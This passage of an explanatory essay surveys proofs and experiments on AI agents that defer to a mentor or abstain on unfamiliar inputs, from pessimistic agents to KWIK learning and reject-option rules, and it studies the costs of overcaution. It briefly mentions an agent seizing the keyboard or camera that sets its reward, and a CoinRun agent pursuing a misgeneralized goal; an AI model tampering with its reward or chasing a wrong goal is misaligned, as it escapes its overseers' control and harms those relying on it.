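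Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the worst case an algorithm must either ask for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. An algorithm can avoid this dilemma if we assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies simple enough to learn. This is again a realizability assumption, but about the mentor instead of the world.

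The distance measure must also reflect danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually mean about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing size as an ordinary number would violate the assumption, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to construct such a description itself, but it must be able to measure distances in one without error.

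### How many questions the bound allows

For a run of *T* steps with states described by *n* numbers, the theorem bounds the expected number of questions by a constant times *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Dividing by *T* gives the share of steps on which the agent may ask, which is *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) with the constants dropped. This share goes to zero as the run gets longer, but much more slowly when *n* is large.

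| Numbers describing a state (*n*) | Share of steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run at which the share reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 steps |

An agent that took a billion steps per second would need about 10^35 seconds to complete 10^44 steps, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The number of steps is so large because the number of cases the agent needs multiplies with each added measurement. If it needs a recorded case every tenth of the way along each measurement, it needs about 10 cases for one measurement, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. The same growth puts most test images outside the convex hull of the training images.

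These figures come from an upper bound, so they don't show that every safe agent must ask this often. A different algorithm might ask far fewer questions, particularly in an environment with structure it can exploit. But the figures are realistic for this algorithm with the theorem's settings, because the random questions alone occur at exactly the rate in the table, even if every state is familiar. A designer could lower that rate, but the bound on expected damage would rise roughly in inverse proportion.

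The bound on lost reward has the same exponent and an additional logarithm. If all the unknown constants equal 1, the bound for ten measurements and a million steps is a loss of about 7 per step. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the loss could never exceed 1 anyway. A guarantee that holds for sufficiently long runs may therefore place no real limit on losses in any run that is practical to carry out.

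Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as only barely sublinear when *n* is large, meaning that the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. One of its components takes a lot of computation. The agent must observe its state completely and know a set of policies that includes the mentor's. It must also measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they call that a major open problem. Ordinary methods can fall far short of this, as did the detector that could barely separate dogs from airplanes, cats and trucks.

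They also point out that their agent begins with no data and learns only by asking. Initial examples would remove the need to cover the whole space with questions and could improve the bounds considerably. This matters for the usefulness objection because actual AI systems start with enormous amounts of training data. A system trained on millions of routine furnace runs would have little reason to ask about the next one. But the examples help only in the regions they cover. If a laboratory explores materials unlike any in the records, the agent still has to learn about that region by asking, and the discouraging bounds apply there again.

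### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make an agent cautious without measuring distances between states. Their agent has a possibly infinite list of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions. The agent gives each model a probability, called its weight, and updates the weights with experience using Bayes' rule.

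To choose a plan, the agent takes the most probable models in order until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level *β*. It rates each plan by the expected reward in whichever of those models is worst for it, then picks the plan with the best rating. Suppose there are three models and two plans:

| | Model 1 (weight 0.6) | Model 2 (weight 0.3) | Model 3 (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
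| New plan | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

An agent that maximized the ordinary average would choose the new plan, which averages 0.6, over the familiar one, which averages 0.5. With *β* = 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers models 1 and 2, whose weights total 0.9. The new plan's worst case is then 0.2, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. With *β* = 0.5, it would consider only model 1 and choose the new plan.

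An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its pessimistic estimate by more than a random positive margin. In the example, the pessimistic estimate is 0.5. If the agent draws model 1 and a mentor who would try the new plan, the difference is 0.4. With a margin spread evenly between 0 and 2, it defers one time in five. It also defers whenever even its best plan has a worst case of zero. Because these are the only two triggers, the agent may not ask for help with an input that is quite unfamiliar.

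Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually either exceeds what the mentor could expect from the same position or falls short by an arbitrarily small amount, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, applies to any event that has never happened and that a computer could recognize within certain limits on time and memory. If *β* is high enough, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause the event, though the mentor might. This holds even if the designers never described the event or thought of it.

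The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Suppose the event is heating the furnace above 1,200 °C. Until someone does this, both worlds produce exactly the same observations, so no evidence can count against the imaginary one. Its weight stays at a fixed ratio *c* to that of the true model. If *β* is high enough, the agent always includes the imaginary world when looking for the worst case, so it rates any plan that would overheat the furnace at zero. It then chooses another plan or asks for help.

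The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least 1 − (1 − *β*)/(*c* × *w*), where *w* is the initial weight of the true model. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1, this lower bound is 90% for *β* = 0.9999, but for *β* = 0.99, which sounds cautious, it is negative and so guarantees nothing. A long initial period in which the mentor acts would help, since the true model would gain weight before the agent took over.

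### Good events without precedent

That proof does not depend on the event being bad. For example, the event could be the agent outputting a valid formal proof of a famous open conjecture. A computer can check such a proof quickly, so the theorem may well cover this event. There is also an imaginary world in which the reward stops forever as soon as the proof appears, and no evidence has ever counted against that world. If *β* is high enough, the agent would avoid outputting the proof for the same reason that it avoids overheating the furnace. A corollary named "Change is useless" states the general result that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event has no value to the agent as a means to its goal.

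The mentor can still output the proof first. If the reward continues, that rules out the imaginary world, and the agent is free to produce such proofs from then on. On this account, people have to make discoveries before the agent can repeat and apply them. That would be a large loss in research, and it grows over time because the agent defers less often, giving the mentor fewer chances to set a precedent.

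The theorem can forbid any particular unprecedented event if *β* is high enough, but no single *β* below 1 forbids them all. The proof only guarantees that the agent considers imaginary worlds whose weight exceeds 1 − *β*. The weights add up to 1, so with *β* = 0.9999, fewer than 10,000 worlds can meet that condition at any moment. This explains how the agent avoids paralysis even though something unprecedented happens every day, such as the Bitcoin blockchain reaching a new record length. It also limits the protection, because if the agent gives more weight to simpler models, as such agents often do, the theorem is strongest for events that are simple to describe and weakest for complicated ones. It could therefore block a simple, wonderful discovery and still allow a complicated disaster.

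Cohen and Hutter claim that pessimism is "not crippling" to the pursuit of reward because the agent can at least match its mentor, so the claim is relative to what the mentor could do. In an informal appendix, they argue that a somewhat pessimistic agent should do modestly better than a human mentor, unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases. They expect an agent with no pessimism to outperform people on most tasks because it would be close to optimal and people are not. They also suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have observed, whereas a 99% pessimistic agent should exploit them.

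The argument is plausible for finding better ways to do known things. A plant's records may hold a pattern linking humidity to cracked tiles that no engineer has noticed, and the agent could use it without causing any new kind of event. The argument is much weaker for discoveries, because there is no evidence yet about what happens after them. The appendix discusses a bad event that the theorem would block, in which an agent seizes control of the keyboard or camera that determines its reward, but it doesn't discuss any good ones. A pessimistic agent would presumably hold back as long as it thought its reward might depend on whether its operators are satisfied. Cohen and Hutter warn that they haven't settled even this case.

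A successor paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), replaces worst-case planning with a simpler method, assigning negative value to novelty. Its agent maximizes expected value almost all the time, and the frequency of mentor interventions approaches zero. The proofs include rates of convergence, whereas the 2020 results hold only in the limit and don't specify how many steps the agent needs before it performs well. But penalizing novelty itself is even more directly open to the objection that it makes the agent less useful.

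### The mentor as benchmark

Plaut and colleagues, like Cohen and Hutter, measure an agent's success against its mentor's. If the mentor is a mediocre chemist, an agent that only matches the mentor still satisfies the guarantee. Both results allow for the agent to do better, but neither guarantees that it will.

The two agents differ in how much they can improve on their mentors. The agent of Plaut and colleagues never observes rewards, and its default algorithm learns only to predict the mentor's choices. It might do better than the mentor by luck, but it can't discover that some other action is better. The pessimistic agent does observe rewards, and Cohen and Hutter give a small example of it using them. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of 1/2, and so averages 3/4. In the long run the agent gets a higher average reward by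 choosing heads, an action the mentor already takes, more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also show in another corollary that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take in the same circumstances, provided that a computer can recognize such actions within the theorem's limits.

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their agent, Mentee, defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot by watching. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, dispensers that often gave 1 point, and traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than its mentor. It also did better than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. This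 shows that an agent can learn about danger from one source and work out for itself how to earn rewards. But a mentor who wanders at random is easy to beat, and when Mentee doesn't defer, it simply maximizes expected reward and could still destroy itself through a wrong generalization.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had found a formal guarantee for completely general environments that went beyond matching a benchmark without dooming the agent. That gap is serious for anyone hoping to prove that a cautious system can do original science, but less so for a company that would be glad to have a thousand copies of its best engineer. An agent that matched a first-rate mentor while taking up very little of that person's time would be extremely useful, if it could do so within a realistic number of steps.

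### Exceeding a mentor who is safe but rarely right

Kosoy proves a stronger result in a narrower setting. The benchmark is the best possible policy, and the advisor may be far from it. The advisor only has to be "sane", which means two things. It never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it has at least some small probability *ε* of taking an optimal action. (This *ε* has nothing to do with the distance threshold above.)

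The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each about both the environment and the advisor. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis according to their current probabilities and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions, and the agent goes ahead. If the advisor would never take the action under even one remaining hypothesis, the agent delegates to the advisor. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become very improbable.

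Suppose an advisor has a 1% chance of choosing the optimal action at each step and otherwise does something harmless but useless. The advisor would complete a project of 100 such steps alone with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The agent can learn which steps are best and take all of them, so it can achieve something its advisor practically never would, using only steps the advisor might take. This is a formal counterpart of getting a new number from the familiar rules of long multiplication, and it is the most encouraging of these proofs for research.

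The agent also asks rarely. If it plans about *H* steps ahead, the number of delegations grows like *H*^(1/4) and the regret like *H*^(3/4). With the constants dropped and *H* equal to 100 million, it delegates about 100 times and loses about 1% of the possible reward. These formulas don't depend on dimension, but they require a finite number of states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that in a finite world an agent with enough time can ask about every state, whereas a real agent never meets exactly the same state twice. The constants also grow with the number of hypotheses *N*, at least as fast as *N*^(3/2). A thousand hypotheses, far fewer than a serious model of chemistry would contain, multiply the regret bound by more than 30,000. Over 100 million steps, the bound then exceeds the total possible reward and guarantees nothing.

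Kosoy's agent is also confined to steps that the advisor has some chance of taking. If the best next step requires an idea that would never occur to the advisor, the second condition of sanity fails, and the proof no longer applies.

### When no mentor knows the answer

In these models a mentor always responds to a question with an action, but the action may be a bad one. Suppose the mentor in the "Heaven or Hell" problem doesn't know which action is which and has settled on the wrong one. An agent that asks will follow the mentor into Hell. Its regret compared with the mentor will be zero, so the guarantee of Plaut and colleagues holds even though the outcome is the worst possible. In Kosoy's setting the same mentor doesn't count as sane, so there is no guarantee.

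Bad advice can be worse than none if the agent trusts it. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations of agents that learn from flawed experts. An expert that chose uniformly at random didn't reduce the agent's regret. An adversarial expert whose choices were rarely optimal raised regret above that of an agent with no information, because the expert's behavior led the agent to conclude that it was in a completely different world.

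A mentor who doesn't know the answer may still know something safe to do. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* needs only that from its mentors, who don't have to recognize every catastrophic action. For example, a chemist who can't predict whether a new compound will explode can advise against making it, or suggest making a milligram behind a shield. Both answers are safe, but the second also advances the research. It works because the chemist has found a trial whose failure would do little damage.

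In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor. At each step it can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs and behaves unpredictably elsewhere. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can make the agent's average regret shrink to zero. The agent has no safe way to learn where acting would be rewarded, so it must either abstain forever and give up any reward it might have earned, or risk an unlimited loss.

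The outlook is better when some inputs are only slightly unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that learns only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic, which essentially means on inputs close to familiar ones. A materials laboratory could work this way by changing one ingredient a little at a time and using each result to judge the next change. It wouldn't need anyone who already knew the answers, but it couldn't jump directly to a material that wasn't similar to any it had already tested.

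## Proofs about deferring only when hypotheses disagree

A system can sometimes answer correctly about an input far from everything in its records, when every rule that fits the records gives the same answer there. Li, Littman and Walsh turned this idea into a mathematical framework, usually called KWIK, in *Knows What It Knows* (2008).

In the opening example, an agent must find the cheapest of three routes. Three numbers describe each stretch of road, and the cost of a stretch is a weighted sum of them. The agent can see the numbers but doesn't know the weights. On its first trip it takes the middle route, which costs 13 in total, and learns that a stretch with the numbers [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1.

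The bottom route includes a stretch the agent has never tried, [0, 1, 1]. This equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the agent can work out that the bottom route costs 14 without taking it. The top route includes [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the known stretches can produce, so its cost could be anything. The agent tries that route, finds that the unknown stretch costs 0 and the whole route costs 12, and can now calculate the cost of any stretch. After the first trip, the weights [1, 1, 1] fit everything the agent had seen. An agent that guessed those weights would have estimated 14 for both other routes and stayed on the middle one forever.

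Both stretches were new, so novelty-based abstention would have declined both. The KWIK agent had to find out the cost of only one. If *d* numbers describe each stretch and the costs are exact, it never has to find out more than *d* costs, or ten when there are ten numbers. With ten numbers, the distance-based algorithm of Plaut and colleagues might ask on about half the steps in a run of a million. The difference comes from assuming that cost is a weighted sum of the numbers, which is a much stronger assumption than that similar states call for similar actions.

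### The rules of the framework

A KWIK learner starts with a class of hypotheses that includes the correct one. In each round, an adversary picks an input, and the learner either answers or says "I don't know". It sees the correct output only if it says "I don't know". If any answer is off by more than *ε*, the whole run fails. The probability of failure must be at most *δ*, and there must be a limit on the total number of "I don't know" replies.

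The guarantee holds even when an adversary picks the inputs, so new inputs don't have to resemble old ones. Much of learning theory assumes that they do, so its results rarely apply to unfamiliar situations.

The system has to ask many more questions if the outcome is partly random. Suppose a recipe sometimes cracks in the furnace, and the system has to estimate how often to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Li and colleagues' bound of ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²), with *δ* and *ε* both 0.05, comes to 738 trials for that recipe. For weighted sums with noise, their bound on the number of questions grows like *d*³/*ε*⁴ instead of *d*.

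### Counting questions at the furnace

If the class is finite and there is no noise, a simple procedure called enumeration works. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. If they all agree, it answers. Otherwise, it asks for the correct answer and discards the hypotheses that contradict it. The system asks only when hypotheses disagree, so each question eliminates at least one. The correct hypothesis is never eliminated, so a system that starts with *N* hypotheses asks at most *N* − 1 questions.

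In the ceramics plant, suppose four rules fit the engineers' records: accept what is cool, accept what is lead-free, accept what is both, and accept what is both and contains only known elements. The engineers actually object only to lead. Recipes then arrive in this order:

| Recipe | Remaining rules that accept it | What happens | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, lead-free, new element | cool; lead-free; both | system asks, engineer accepts | 3 |
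| Cool, leaded, known elements | cool | system asks, engineer rejects | 2 |
| Hot, lead-free, known elements | lead-free | system asks, engineer accepts | 1 |
| Hot, lead-free, new element | lead-free | system accepts by itself | 1 |

The system asks three questions, the most the bound allows, and will never ask another, however odd later recipes are. If the hot, lead-free recipe had come first, the engineer's answer would have eliminated the other three rules at once.

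Li and colleagues compare enumeration with memorization, in which a learner answers only about inputs it has already asked about. In their example, one of a bar's *n* patrons starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. A learner that memorizes may have to ask about all 2^*n* possible groups of patrons, while one that enumerates the possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker needs at most *n*(*n* − 1) questions. For 20 patrons, that is about a million questions compared with 380.

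Memorization is the strictest form of novelty-based abstention, so the example shows how many abstentions the narrower rule can avoid. But this reduction depends on knowing beforehand that there is exactly one troublemaker and one peacemaker.

### Rules that are easy to learn only by making mistakes

For some classes of hypotheses, enumeration hardly helps. Suppose a recipe is good only if it meets every condition on a hidden list drawn from *n* possible conditions. A learner that says "no" whenever it is unsure finds the list after at most *n* + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that a learner that must never be wrong can need a number of questions that grows like 2^(*n*/2). With 40 possible conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second can need about a million questions, ignoring constants.

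*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), gives a more extreme example, in which exactly one of 2^*n* inputs is positive. A learner that always predicts "negative" makes one mistake and then knows which input is positive, but one that can't risk a mistake may have to ask about as many as 2^*n* − 1 inputs.

A search for a new superconductor looks a lot like this, since nearly every candidate fails. But the single mistake may be more harmful than it sounds. In the model of Sayedi and colleagues, the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction. In a laboratory, if the system wrongly predicts that a material won't work and nobody makes it, nobody finds out about the error, and that one mistake means missing the discovery.

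### What a few mistakes save

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many questions a learner can save if it may make up to *k* mistakes. For *N* hypotheses, they prove that (*k* + 1) × *N*^(1/(*k*+1)) questions are enough. With 1,000 hypotheses, the limits are as follows:

| Mistakes allowed | Calculation | Questions at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 (enumeration needs only 999) |
| 1 | 2 × √1,000 | 63 |
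| 2 | 3 × ∛1,000 | 30 |

With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many hypotheses give each answer. If fewer than √1,000, or about 32, are in the minority, it goes with the majority. Otherwise it asks, and the answer eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, because each side has at least that many. That can happen about 31 times before the hypotheses run out. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 32 hypotheses are left, and the learner switches to enumeration, which needs at most 30 or so more questions. A slightly improved version lowers the limit on total questions from 63 to about 45. With ten mistakes allowed, the learner needs no questions, because it can always follow the majority and each mistake removes at least half of the hypotheses.

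The problem is closely related to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, a person has to try the floors in order, because a break ends the experiment. With two, the person can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to test the floors skipped since the last safe drop. In a 1,000-floor building, the second egg reduces the worst case from about 1,000 drops to about 45.

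By these limits, allowing one mistake saves 936 questions, and allowing a second saves only 33 more. If a question costs the plant $20, allowing the first mistake saves money if a mistake costs less than about $19,000, and allowing the second saves money only if it costs less than $660. Insisting on no mistakes at all is therefore by far the most expensive part of the policy, though it may be worth the expense if a mistake would kill someone.

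These figures describe the worst order in which inputs could arrive. Suppose the 1,000 hypotheses are possible upper limits on temperature. In the worst order, each answer rules out only one limit, so the system asks 999 times. If it could choose what to ask about, it would start in the middle and halve the range each time, and it would need only ten questions. Taylor and colleagues discuss this approach, called active learning, as a way to resolve ambiguity in the tank classifier. It helps a research system that designs its own experiments more than one that has to judge whatever inputs arrive.

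The kind of mistake a system makes also matters. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for rules of the form "positive if at least one of these features is present". In the furnace example, a recipe is harmful if it contains at least one harmful ingredient, and nobody knows which of 100 ingredients are harmful. The system calls a recipe harmless only if it has already cleared every ingredient. If exactly one ingredient is in doubt, it asks. If two or more are in doubt and none is known to be harmful, it calls the recipe harmful without asking.

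The system makes at most 50 mistakes, and each one reduces the limit on questions, initially 100, by two. Every mistake is a false alarm, so no harmful recipe gets into the furnace. This is close to what a cautious plant operator would want, although somebody still has to discover that a rejected recipe was harmless. The guarantee also assumes that harm comes from single ingredients, so it would fail for harmful combinations such as bleach and ammonia.

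### How much an error-free system can answer

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied coverage, the share of inputs a system can handle by itself after training, for a system that must never be wrong. Counting questions doesn't measure this share. Their system trains on a fixed set of examples, then defers whenever the hypotheses that fit those examples disagree.

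They prove that no other error-free strategy has higher coverage. Suppose another strategy answers "accept" on an input where two consistent hypotheses disagree. The data doesn't rule out the hypothesis that rejects the input, so the answer could be wrong. Any system that defers less often is therefore either making stronger assumptions or risking errors.

For *N* hypotheses and *m* training examples, coverage is at least 1 − (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/*m*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the system answers at least 93% of inputs. With 1,000 examples the guarantee drops to 30%, and with 100 examples there is no guarantee.

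Avoiding every error can again mean giving up many decisions. For a system that always answers, the corresponding limit on errors depends on the logarithm of *N*, and with the same 10,000 examples it is about 0.1%. By these bounds, a plant might give up as many as 7% of its decisions to avoid being wrong about one in a thousand. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some classes the loss of coverage can be that large, up to a constant factor.

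Only half of this guarantee holds for unfamiliar inputs. If the correct hypothesis is on the list, an answer that all consistent hypotheses agree on is correct for any input. But the 93% is an average over inputs from the same source as the training examples, so the system might decline every input from elsewhere.

Even a simple infinite class of hypotheses, such as straight lines, can reduce coverage to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener take points on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with a straight line between them as the correct boundary. However many training points there are, another line also fits them but cuts off a sliver of one arc between two neighboring points. A new point almost always falls in such a gap, where the lines disagree, so the system declines it. The region where all the lines agree ends at the straight segments between training points, and the arc bulges past them,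 much as new images fall outside the convex hull of old ones.

That arrangement was deliberately chosen to be difficult. If the points come from a finite mixture of normal (bell-shaped) distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener can again guarantee some coverage, although the number of examples required rises steeply with the number of measurements per point. They also show that a system can apply the rule to straight boundaries without listing infinitely many of them. The system adds the new point to the training set, first as a positive example and then as a negative one, and checks each time whether a straight boundary still separates the two groups. If such a boundary exists in both cases, the system declines.

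### Why the rule collapses if anything is possible

As at the furnace, adding enough rules to the list turns ambiguity-based deferral into novelty-based abstention. The proof is short.

Let the class contain every possible way of labelling the inputs as "accept" or "reject". Take any input *x* that isn't in the training data and any hypothesis *h* that fits the data. Let *h′* be the labelling that differs from *h* only at *x*. The class contains *h′* because it contains every labelling, and *h′* fits the data because *x* isn't in it. So two hypotheses that fit the data disagree about *x*, and the system must defer on *x* and, by the same argument, on every other unseen input.

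The system then just memorizes, answering only when an input exactly repeats an earlier one. More data doesn't help, because an answer about one input carries no information about any other. Allowing mistakes hardly helps either, because an adversary can make any guess about an unseen input wrong, so each allowed mistake replaces only one question instead of hundreds.

The deferral rule can therefore preserve usefulness only if the hypotheses are restricted or weighted unequally. With unequal weights, the system can answer when nearly all the weight is on one side. Suppose the rules that ignore recipe A's new element have 95% of the weight, and the rules that reject it have 5%. A system that tolerates 10% disagreement accepts the recipe. But every past recipe fits both sets of rules equally well, so the 95% can't have come from the records. It reflects the designers' belief that simple rules,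 or rules that ignore new elements, are more likely to be right.

Scientists often have good grounds for beliefs of this sort. Engineers can calculate the load on an unbuilt bridge because mechanics excludes nearly all the ways steel could conceivably behave. A system that used well-tested theory to restrict its hypotheses could act in many unfamiliar situations without asking. Toxicology has fewer laws to exclude bad hypotheses, and a small change to a molecule can turn a drug into a poison. A system with a careful list of hypotheses would often have to ask there.

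Nobody has a satisfactory restriction for large neural networks. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as short lists of hypotheses or weighted sums of a few numbers. They also considered systems that spread probability over many possible settings of a classifier. Such a system could become uncertain about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day if one of its variables represented how much brightness matters, but they thought getting the right variables was quite difficult in practice. *Ambiguity Detection*, a forum post about the same problem, proposes penalizing a classifier for the share of all possible inputs that it treats as recognizable. This would make the classifier more cautious, but would also bring it closer to declining whatever is new.

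### When every hypothesis is wrong

A short list has the opposite danger. In the furnace example, the engineer accepted a recipe with a harmless new element, which eliminated the only rule against new elements. Suppose the next recipe is lead-free but contains a different new element that gives off toxic fumes. The system accepts it, because the only rule left is to accept what is lead-free. Applying the procedure more carefully would not have prevented this, because the correct rule, "no lead and none of that element", was never on the list.

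Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They require the bound on the number of questions to hold even when the correct hypothesis is missing, but they don't require the system's answers to be accurate in that case. A plant manager could therefore see the system ask fewer and fewer questions, as the theory predicts, while it was confidently wrong.

The error may also persist. In the KWIK framework, the system sees the correct output only when it asks, and it doesn't ask when its hypotheses agree. If it has been accepting toxic recipes, nothing in the procedure will reveal the mistake. It would help to ask occasional random questions about cases where the hypotheses agree, like the random questions Plaut and colleagues' agent asks. If the plant checked 1% of the system's decisions at random, about 100 such errors would occur on average before a check caught one, though people would presumably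 notice toxic fumes sooner.

Designers can make the list longer without adding many questions, provided that each addition is itself restricted. Li and colleagues describe how to run several KWIK learners side by side, one for each kind of rule. The system asks a question whenever a learner is unsure or two learners disagree, and it drops any learner that turns out to be wrong. They argue that the total number of questions is at most the sum of the learners' separate limits plus one less than the number of learners. Ten kinds of rule that need at most ten questions each would therefore need no more than 109 together. A longer list is more likely to include the correct rule, but it is never certain to.

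Another approach allows for the correct rule to be missing from the hypotheses and requires only that one of them comes close to it. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, proved that a learner that is efficient under this weaker assumption still yields an efficient agent. But they found that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of measurements, even for weighted sums. If the number doubled with each measurement, a problem that took 20 questions in the exact case would take about a million.

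El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, settle instead for a learner that abstains on some inputs and performs as well as the best hypothesis in its class on the rest. Under certain conditions, the share of inputs it declines shrinks as the data grow. But the best hypothesis in the class may still be bad. If every rule on the plant's list accepts the toxic recipe, a learner that matches the best of them accepts it too.

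### Theory from 2025 and 2026

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) relaxes other parts of the framework. In its setting, an adversary can corrupt some of the inputs, and abstaining counts against the learner only on the inputs that the adversary left alone. This is closer to ordinary use than KWIK, where an adversary picks everything. The paper proves that over *T* rounds, for any *α* between 0 and 1, some adversary can force a learner into either about *T*^*α* mistakes or about *T*^(1−*α*) needless abstentions.

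Ignoring constants, if *T* is a million and *α* is one third, a learner that makes far fewer than 100 mistakes must abstain needlessly about 10,000 times, or on 1% of inputs. A learner that makes far fewer than ten must do so about 100,000 times, or on 10% of inputs. The paper's best algorithm is considerably worse than this limit. It can keep mistakes to about 32,000 in a million rounds, with at least as many needless abstentions, so it remains unknown how much needless abstention safety requires in this setting.

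*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets a learner name several possible outcomes instead of stopping. The prediction counts as correct if one of them occurs and the true hypothesis allows them all. For example, a system might predict that a new glaze will come out red or brown, and a potter who only wants to avoid blue could go ahead without asking anyone. Kosoy proves that every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible learner makes a roughly constant number of mistakes over a million rounds in the first group, about 1,000 in the second, and about a million in the third. In the third group, then, being able to name several outcomes doesn't prevent frequent mistakes.

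### Putting a price on asking

In KWIK, every mistake is unacceptable and every question is only a small loss. C. K. Chow's rule, from the same work that gave rise to the threshold for declining uncertain labels, assigns a loss to both. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule's general form, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining. If *p* is the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the loss from asking, the system should act when *p* × *L* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *c*/*L*.

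Suppose asking an engineer costs $20, and the system thinks there is a 10% chance that a new glaze is wrong. If it applies the glaze to a single test tile, a mistake costs $50. The expected loss is $5, so it should go ahead, as it should for any chance of error below 40%. If the same glaze is going onto a batch of dishes that the plant can't recall, a mistake costs $1 million. With the same 10% chance of error, the expected loss is $100,000, so the system should ask. It should act alone only if the chance of error is below 1 in 50,000.

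Novelty affects both calculations only through *p*. Most of the cost of declining unfamiliar tasks comes from treating the test tile like the batch of dishes. A laboratory that works mainly with test tiles could let a system try many new things. The calculation assumes that the engineer knows the answer. If nobody does, asking costs $20 and prevents nothing, and the alternative to acting is to leave the glaze unused.

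Chow's rule is also applied to each input separately, so it doesn't account for what the system learns from an answer. At the furnace, one reply could eliminate three rules and make many later questions unnecessary. A system should therefore ask more often early in a project than it would under Chow's rule.

A more serious weakness is that the rule needs a correct value of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. For the dishes, any threshold would be hard to justify. The plant would need about 150,000 error-free trials to be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 1 in 50,000, and it has no trials with a new kind of glaze.

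The new rule also fails to catch an error that all the hypotheses share. If every hypothesis accepts recipe A, the system calculates that *p* is zero and acts no matter how much is at stake. Its designers could reserve, say, 1% probability for the possibility that all the listed hypotheses are wrong. With the test tile, this adds an expected loss of 50 cents, and the system still goes ahead. With the dishes, it adds $10,000, and the system asks. Allowing for the possibility of anything made the unweighted rule useless, but here it makes the system ask only when a mistake would be expensive.

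This depends on knowing which mistakes would do serious harm. If nobody suspects that the new element gives off toxic fumes, the plant will assume that a failed trial would only waste a $50 tile, and the system will put the tile in the furnace.

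## Experiments on systems that may stop or ask

The proofs about asking assume that a system can measure how unfamiliar a situation is or list the rules that fit its data. A trained neural network can do neither by default, so experimenters have to build a trigger, a signal that makes the system ask, and then measure how often it asks and how well it performs. A trigger can respond to novelty, to disagreement among hypotheses, or to low confidence, meaning the network gives even its preferred action a low probability.

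### A game with a misplaced coin

In an early comparison of triggers, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" had both fitted every training level, just as the temperature rule and the lead rule both fitted the furnace records.

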